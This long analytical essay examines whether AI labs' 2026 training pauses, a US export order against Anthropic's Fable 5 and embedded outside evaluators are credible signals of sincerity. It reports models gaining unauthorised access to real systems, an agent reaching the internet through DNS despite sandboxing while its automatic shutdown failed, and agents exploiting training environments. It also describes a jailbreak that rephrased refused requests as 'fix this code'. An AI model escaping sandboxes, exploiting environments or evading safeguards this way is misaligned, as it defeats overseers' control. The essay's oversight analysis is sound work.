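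On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some training. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by outside organisations, so Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. That pause probably overlapped with the report that said no pause was necessary, though the two are compatible because Anthropic had stopped only part of its training. But people who compared the companies in mid-August didn't know that Anthropic had also paused.

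Anthropic gained no publicity from its pause while it was under way, which makes the pause slightly better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic also described earlier halts that had conditions for resuming. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty, and allowed each of those back only after repair. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning. The post does not list those criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they were.

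No published rule required either company's response to the July incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

### OpenAI's September delay

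A real incident soon tested OpenAI's 30-minute rule. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. The monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Although the rule had a clear trigger and a deadline, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours.

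OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and paused the training of its most advanced models again. It said that training would resume once it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. Resuming therefore depends on findings rather than a date. But OpenAI set this condition after the incident and did not specify in it how much testing is enough or who decides.

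The pause is weak evidence of motive, because OpenAI had just told the public that its security was fixed, and even a company acting strategically would have found it hard to carry on as normal. The breadth of the pause is stronger evidence. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, said that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped, meaning that OpenAI was not running them at all. OpenAI thus gave up internal use, which Anthropic had kept while it withheld Mythos.

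In October OpenAI went further and said it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). If OpenAI keeps this restriction when the incidents are no longer in the news, the restriction will be better evidence of its concern than the emergency pause.

### Triggers that miss the danger

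A rule can fail because its trigger is vague or because it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's framework focused on models' capabilities, but the events of the summer also depended on their tendencies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run before the Hugging Face attack, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. A rule requiring a halt at the first sign of such behaviour might have prevented the attack, but it would also have produced many false alarms, because training often rewards models for finding unexpected solutions.

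Anthropic's record shows that a rule with a suitable trigger can still leave gaps in practice. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which required stronger security and more safeguards against the model helping anyone build chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, but applied the protections as a precaution because it could not rule this out. OpenAI used the same standard for Astra 15 months later.

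But from then until April 2026, the filters against weapons requests did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the model's answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The figures come from Anthropic's own August risk report. The gap shows why observers should ask where a safeguard is running as well as when the company announced it. It doesn't show that the original decision was insincere, since Anthropic could have overlooked the gap.

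### Exceptions for what rivals do

In 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would increase the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for loosening its requirements in response to a rival. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge its own change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because a company can lower its own standards a long way and still stay slightly ahead of a careless rival.

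The clause could be correct and still make OpenAI's compliance weaker evidence of sincerity. A sincere company might reasonably decline to make a large sacrifice that no longer protects anyone. But a strategic company would also want the exception, and OpenAI could find grounds for using it because OpenAI assesses the rival and the overall risk. A sincere company could reduce this suspicion by defining the rival's conduct as precisely as it defines its own trigger. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced Astra's release.

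### Revision when a rule binds

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once contained the best-known promise to pause. It said its safety levels implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outran the company's safety procedures. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version without that commitment, PC Gamer reported.

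In its new policy, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others trained and released systems without strong safeguards. Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports instead. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the third version also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it would like everyone to be required to do.

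This is a serious argument, because a cautious company that falls behind loses its influence over how others build AI. But competition was already intense when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and a pause commitment matters most when keeping it would hurt. Amodei says Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, the month it dropped the promise. The old rule might not have stopped Mythos, but Anthropic removed it around the time it was becoming more likely to matter.

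After the change, no promise obliged Anthropic to delay pretraining in November, so fear of being caught breaking one cannot explain the delay. But Anthropic was also free to choose a date that suited it.

OpenAI has also removed a trigger. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that its 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The first version had set a Critical level for content persuasive enough to change almost anyone's mind. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through other policies. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought that other policies did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

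A sincere developer will sometimes need to revise its rules. OpenAI wrote much of its framework when the dangers were theoretical, and keeping a test that no longer measures anything would be foolish. Observers can learn more from how a developer changes a rule than from the fact that it changed. Loosening a rule just as a model is about to break it is much more suspicious than tightening it, or than loosening it only for models not yet in training. By this standard, the changes OpenAI announced in August 2026 look fairly good, because they made the monitoring and security requirements stricter and applied them to Astra at once. The rewritten framework will be a harder test of OpenAI's sincerity if it replaces "halt further development" with something milder.

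The law now makes it harder for developers to revise their frameworks quietly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet this law and European rules, with a section on how it approves changes. Developers can still weaken their rules, but outsiders can examine the reasons they give.

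### DuPont's pledge on CFCs

The chemical company DuPont made a similar promise in 1974. That year, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, told Congress it would stop making them if credible evidence showed they threatened health, and it repeated the pledge in newspaper advertisements in 1975.

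DuPont's pledge required strong action but did not say what evidence would count or who would assess it, and for more than a decade DuPont maintained that the case was unproven. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC consumption in industrialised countries by the end of the century. Three American senators then reminded DuPont of its pledge. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the science did not justify dramatic cuts in emissions.

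On 15 March a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the heavily populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere, and that the evidence strongly implicated man-made chlorine in the Antarctic ozone hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

Historians and business scholars still disagree about why. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, emphasise DuPont's commercial interest in regulation. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity and made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and a ban would create a market for more expensive substitutes that DuPont was well placed to supply. Parson (2003), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, gives much more weight to the scientific assessments and doubts the popular story that DuPont already had substitutes waiting.

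Parson is probably right that the panel's report determined when DuPont acted, because the scientific evidence changed in the 20 days between Heckert's letter and the announcement, while DuPont's commercial position hardly did. But the report also made much stricter regulation likely, so a company that cared only about profit would have had good reason to act before it was forced to. DuPont might have settled the question of its motive by saying in 1975 how large a loss of ozone would make it stop producing CFCs.

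## How much of the evidence to disclose

A published rule such as OpenAI's is of limited use to outsiders who can't see whether the evidence met it. Whoever orders a halt has to decide how much evidence to publish, and everyone else has to work out how to interpret what is left out.

### Why silence looks bad

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers should assume that a seller who proves nothing has the worst goods. The sellers in this theory can hide evidence but can't fake it.

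The same reasoning applies to a developer that halts work on a model because of a test result. Suppose the result is a danger score from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and the developer wants the public to believe the danger was great. If all developers kept their scores secret, the public would assume the average, 50, so developers with higher scores would gain by publishing. Once they did, the public would know that a silent developer had scored below 50 and would assume 25. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 would then publish too, and this would continue until every developer with a score above 0 had published.

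The argument "if they had proof, they would show it" fails when publishing has serious downsides or when there may be no proof to show.

### When honest actors stay silent

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that some sellers with good evidence will keep quiet if disclosing it would harm them. If developers lose the equivalent of 10 points by publishing, those with scores below 20 stay silent and the public assumes they score 10. If they lose 30 points, those with scores below 60 stay silent and the public assumes 30. The more an actor would obviously lose by publishing, the less its silence should count against it.

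Verrecchia's disclosure cost is the same for everyone, but in AI safety the cost often rises with the strength of the evidence, because the most convincing proof that a model can break into computers is a working attack. Suppose the cost is 60% of a developer's score. Even a developer with a score of 100 would be left with 40 after publishing, so if the public assumes that silent developers average 50, no developer publishes and the assumption is correct. But if the public assumes the worst of anyone who is silent, every developer with a score above 0 does better by publishing, including those whose evidence is a working attack. Observers who treat all silence as guilt can therefore push honest developers to publish things that hurt people.

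Ronald Dye considered a different exception in 1985, in which observers do not know whether the evidence exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer has a test result, and a developer without one cannot prove that it has none. Developers with low scores can then hide among those with no score. A developer with a result publishes it only if the score is above about 41, which is also the average score the public assumes for silent developers. If the public becomes 90% sure that a result exists, the threshold falls to 24. Outsiders can therefore put pressure on a silent actor by establishing that it has evidence, even if they can't see the evidence.

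### What honest silence can protect

Strategic actors can use either exception as an excuse to withhold evidence, but an honest actor can partly distinguish itself by stating its reason for withholding and publishing everything that reason doesn't cover.

| What silence protects | Harm from publishing | What the actor can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software flaws | Attackers could use them before anyone repairs them | How many there are, how serious they are, how many experts have confirmed, and a date for the details |
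| Dangerous biology | A missing step could help someone make a weapon | The general kind of task, who ran the test, and how much the model helped people compared with a control group |
| Informants | A detail that few people knew could identify an employee | The conclusion, and whether documents or other witnesses support it |
| Legal position | Opponents could use the statement in a lawsuit | Who decided, when, and under which rule, with a promise of a fuller account when the case ends |
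| Market-sensitive facts | Some investors could trade on news that others lack | One announcement to all investors of the halt and its likely length |
| Intelligence sources | An adversary could work out how the government got its information | The type of threat, the legal authority, and whether legislators with security clearance have seen the evidence |

These reasons last for different lengths of time. A security flaw stops being a reason for silence soon after users install the patch, while an informant may need protection for a whole career. The legal reason is the easiest to abuse, because a lawyer can nearly always find grounds for saying less, and OpenAI's board said very little in 2023. None of the six reasons would normally prevent an actor from saying what conditions would end the halt.

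### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but that Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

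Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government had called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without further details, and given the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

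News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick required a licence for any foreign national to use either model "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that he cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. He also did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

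On 18 June, four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, who could restore access, and what criteria that person would use. They offered a classified meeting if necessary, so secrecy would not have stopped Lutnick from answering.

### What the Amazon researchers found

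Anthropic had given a copy of the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, and much of what the public learned about it came from her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers had used some code with publicly known flaws and some new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

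Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, which a developer could not block without making its model worse at repairing software. However, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she told a newspaper that further work could turn the scripts into proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack.

Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic decided who saw the report, so her opinion may not be typical of what other experts would have thought.

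Anthropic also compared Fable 5 with weaker models. It had a strong stake in the result because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had to withdraw its best product. It reported that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and Anthropic said all eight other models it tested could do this too, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

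If even Haiku 4.5 could exploit the flaw, the example was too easy to show whether the same request would have unlocked abilities that only Fable 5 had. Anthropic maintained that the request would not have unlocked them, but an official could reasonably have wanted a test on harder code.

Anthropic was also selective in what it disclosed. In its 12 June statement, it mentioned the minor flaws but not the exploit code. Yet in July it listed exploit development among the things Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block.

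Other evidence about the safeguards was mixed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic itself had reported this when it launched the model. But Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described their view accurately, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards it had found inadequate.

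### The government's reasons and the suspicion they met

David Sacks, the White House adviser, gave the main public defence of the order. He said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the government had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reported that he also denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. An official told Axios that the administration had singled out Anthropic because no other company's models had reached Mythos's level. The official wanted the government's own systems hardened before anyone released a model that strong.

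In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), he said that CAISI makes such assessments. He also acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order, but said the law did not require them to.

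Two people backed the government's concern despite having reasons not to. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so Jassy's warning put his company's money at risk. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, said he agreed with the Republican administration that the models' reach into federal and financial systems was very concerning, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Critics had grounds for suspicion as well. Senator Mark Warner, also a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration had repeatedly been willing to weaken other export controls and had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". Sacks was already a critic of the company. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Lutnick had used powers that Congress did not design for publicly available AI systems.

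There may also have been an older concern that neither side emphasised. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other outlets identified it as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The *Post* reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic launched Fable 5.

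This dispute would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The Amazon jailbreak doesn't explain that, because nobody with access to Mythos 5 needed to get around Fable 5's safeguards. If the dispute was the main reason for the order, the security concern was real and predated the Amazon report, and the public spent two weeks arguing about the wrong evidence.

### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He credited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but did not explain further, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. His statement, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to an evaluation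 of the models' current "diversion risks", meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users.

According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic gave more detail, saying it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

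The new filter fits the security explanation, because officials had demanded a fix and lifted the order once they had one. The other terms are harder to interpret. A government worried about hacking would want to test models early, but so would one that wanted power over what companies release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for sharing models before release. The controls lasted only 18 days, which counts against the theory that officials simply wanted to ruin Anthropic, but officials may still have welcomed an excuse to make the company comply with their wishes.

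### A severity score for jailbreaks

After the order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common score for jailbreak severity. Under the July draft, assessors rate a jailbreak on four questions and add the ratings to get a level from 0 to 4. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

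| Question | What earns a high rating | The Amazon technique, judging by public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | It greatly speeds up the work of experts | None, if Anthropic's comparison is right; officials disagreed |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it work for? | The same trick works on many targets | It worked on several flaws, but Anthropic called it narrow |
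| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort does an attack then take? | A single prompt is enough | The prompt was simple, but several manual steps followed |
| Discoverability: how easily can attackers find it? | It is already public or very easy to guess | A programmer could type "fix this code" by accident |

With such a score, Lutnick could have put four numbers in his letter without revealing how the jailbreak worked. If he had claimed a large capability gain, the dispute would have narrowed to whether weaker models could do the same thing, which a third party with the Amazon report could have tested in a few days. A low score would have made a worldwide ban look disproportionate, and a high one would have made it harder for Anthropic to call the finding minor.

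The draft has a rule that happens to suit Anthropic. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as level 0, however easy it is to find and use. This is sensible if attackers really gain nothing, but the result then depends on one comparison, which the developer may have run itself. The standard also loosens as other models improve. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that exposed the Log4Shell software flaw would have been severe in December 2021 and would score zero today. One developer could lower the scores for jailbreaks of everyone else's models by releasing a strong model without safeguards.

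CNAS proposed a similar four-part rating but would have the government apply it. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, and match the response to its severity, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. Officials would therefore have to compare models before acting. Neither score would have helped with the dispute over who was receiving Mythos, because both rate jailbreaks rather than customers.

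### Disclosing part of the evidence

An actor that cannot publish everything can publish a report with the dangerous details redacted. A redacted report on the Amazon findings could have stated how many programs the researchers tested and how weaker models did, but left out the wording of the prompt. However, the prompt turned out to be the most informative detail. Once Moussouris revealed that it was "fix this code", outsiders could see why she thought the danger was small. Without those words, the report would have looked more alarming than the original. The redactor can also hide embarrassing facts unless someone independent checks each deletion.

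Delayed publication works better for secrets that expire, such as unpatched flaws. The date should be fixed, because an actor that promises to explain "when appropriate" can wait until nobody is interested. Anthropic's reporting scheme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets outside researchers publish their findings once they have coordinated the timing with the company. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* considers this much more transparent than usual, since most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure schemes. But even a prompt explanation can come too late. A full account of the June order 90 days afterwards would not have helped customers who lost the model for 18 days.

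People with security clearance can be briefed immediately, as the four members of Congress suggested. They can usually share their conclusion but not their reasons, so the public has to trust them instead of the original actor. This is an improvement only if the actor did not choose them, which is one argument for having permanent outside reviewers.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from the hash, or find a second file with the same hash. If an actor publishes a hash today and the file next year, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the file existed when the hash was published. A short or predictable file needs random text added before hashing, because otherwise outsiders could hash every likely version until one matched.

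In April 2026, Anthropic published hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, of documents on flaws and attacks that Mythos Preview had found. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They admitted in a footnote that the hashes proved nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

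The promise had a gap because the 135 days begin when Anthropic reports a flaw. Anthropic could postpone the deadline by reporting late, and it had thousands of findings waiting for human review. It has since made the process easier to follow by maintaining a public ledger, which had 7,349 hashes by 2 November and shows which flaws it has reported (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the ledger with a mark beside it. Without that record, someone could commit to many contradictory claims, quietly drop the hashes of the false ones, and reveal only those that came true.

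However, the commitment dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. To prove when a hash appeared, an outsider needs an independent copy of the page from that time. The hashes in the April post are better evidence of timing because many people read the post when it came out.

Some of the April claims have become easier to check. Carlini and colleagues had described a flaw in software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on shared computers, but they didn't name the program. The November list of published flaws includes one in Firecracker that fits the description. Only a document matching the April hash would prove that it is the same flaw.

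The ledger also comes with false-positive figures of the kind Khlaaf wanted in April. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the 244-page system card for Mythos did not even count the new flaws. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by Claude models and confirmed 94.2% of them. The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic prioritises the ones that look most serious, so the rest may be less reliable. Maintainers had repaired 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

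On the day of a halt, a developer could also publish a hash of the memo that records its reasons, with a date for releasing the memo. Outsiders would then know that a document existed. In terms of Dye's theory, the developer could no longer hide among actors that have no evidence, and if it refused to release the memo on the promised date, people could reasonably assume the worst. But a strategic developer could write a memo full of safety concerns just to release it later. The memo would be more convincing if it also recorded the commercial arguments, including whether the model was already late.

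The Commerce Department could have published a hash of its risk evaluation on 12 June without revealing any of its intelligence. When Kessler told Congress five weeks later that the order rested on such an evaluation, legislators with clearance could have used the hash to check whether the document they were shown was the one that existed when Lutnick sent his letter.

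## Outside checks and decision-makers without a stake

A published hash can prove that a memo existed on the day of a halt, but not that the memo is honest. A developer that wants people to believe its reasons can let outsiders examine the evidence or leave the decision to people who gain nothing from it. Either way, the public has to trust those people, so it matters who chose them and what they stand to gain or lose.

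### Claims that outsiders can check

In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that developers should make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. For example, "We did no training on this model between 1 and 14 August" is verifiable if an outsider can inspect the company's computing records, whereas "We take safety seriously" is too vague. The paper's proposals included third-party audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and better records of how developers build their systems.

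Brundage later founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. In January 2026 he and another group of co-authors set out a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would use deep access to non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security. The scheme's four levels of assurance range from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

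In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is too early to talk about verification. Nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system, and companies' claims about that risk are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra would rather have investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Cotra works at the non-profit evaluator METR but was giving a personal view.

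This objection matters less for a halt than for a claim that a model is safe. An investigator with the right records can find out when a training run stopped and when the company had planned to launch, even if nobody can measure the danger precisely.

### How embedded evaluators work

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with lasting, employee-like access to the company. They would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He admitted that without them, Anthropic still chose what to include in its reports and what to omit.

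Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic chose all three, and the arrangement began on 15 October. Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment from AI companies. Accenture fits this standard less clearly, because in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate customers.

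Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and desks and can use nearly the same internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. That is extensive access for judging whether a model is dangerous, but judging why executives halted it would also require launch schedules, sales forecasts and meeting minutes, which a risk team may never see.

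Access also makes the evaluator a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

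Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms are better than earlier ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company could have silently withdrawn before approving the use of its information. Later, the agreement for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) let Anthropic block the whole review.

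| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | The company's power over publication | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | Their most capable internal models, and private information on how staff used and monitored them | It could redact its own information or leave silently | Companies removed some supporting detail |
| Review of Anthropic's August report on misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | It could redact or veto anything | Anthropic redacted nothing |
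| Assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research speed, October | A private risk report and extensive other internal data | It could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The harshest terms led to no redactions, probably because the reviewers had seen only one report. A company will want to remove more when an evaluator has seen more.

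### When the evaluator and the company disagree

Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

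Anthropic's public statement left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company felt, though it was not false. The public would not have known this without an outsider who had read both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

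METR could tell the public about this disagreement but could not show most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it redacted information that might speed up other developers. The motive could plausibly be safety or, just as plausibly, commercial advantage. METR was free to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

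METR also could not make Anthropic act on METR's view of the threshold. If an embedded evaluator believes a trigger has been met and the company disagrees, the company still decides whether to halt.

An evaluator could be more useful in confirming a halt the company has already announced. The main doubt about Anthropic's delay of pretraining is whether it had really planned to start in November. If Anthropic showed METR the original schedule, METR could settle that in one sentence, which would reveal almost nothing to competitors.

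### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, lying to them is a crime, and regulators can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice. Banks pay much of the cost of some regulators through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose or dismiss their examiners. Anthropic, by contrast, invited METR in and could end the arrangement.

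METR has an advantage over the bank examiners because it can publish, while they usually keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. But publishing is almost the only power METR has, so each redaction weakens it more than it would weaken a regulator who could act in private.

Legal powers are not enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

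In November, Amodei proposed a law that would cover auditing and embedded evaluators. If the law made them compulsory, a company could no longer escape scrutiny by ending a voluntary agreement. But the company might still be able to choose a lenient evaluator.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much that choice can matter. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) studied auditors who measured factory pollution. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became far less likely to report falsely that a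 factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed to the result. Assigning AI evaluators at random would be difficult while so few organisations have the skills. But a central fund would be easy to set up, and a second team could repeat some of METR's work.

### The charge that METR is too close to the companies

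Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

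Gyges's accusations about METR's finances are more complicated. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. The philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, once supported the research centre from which METR separated. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR also received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant this money for METR, but admits to having no proof.

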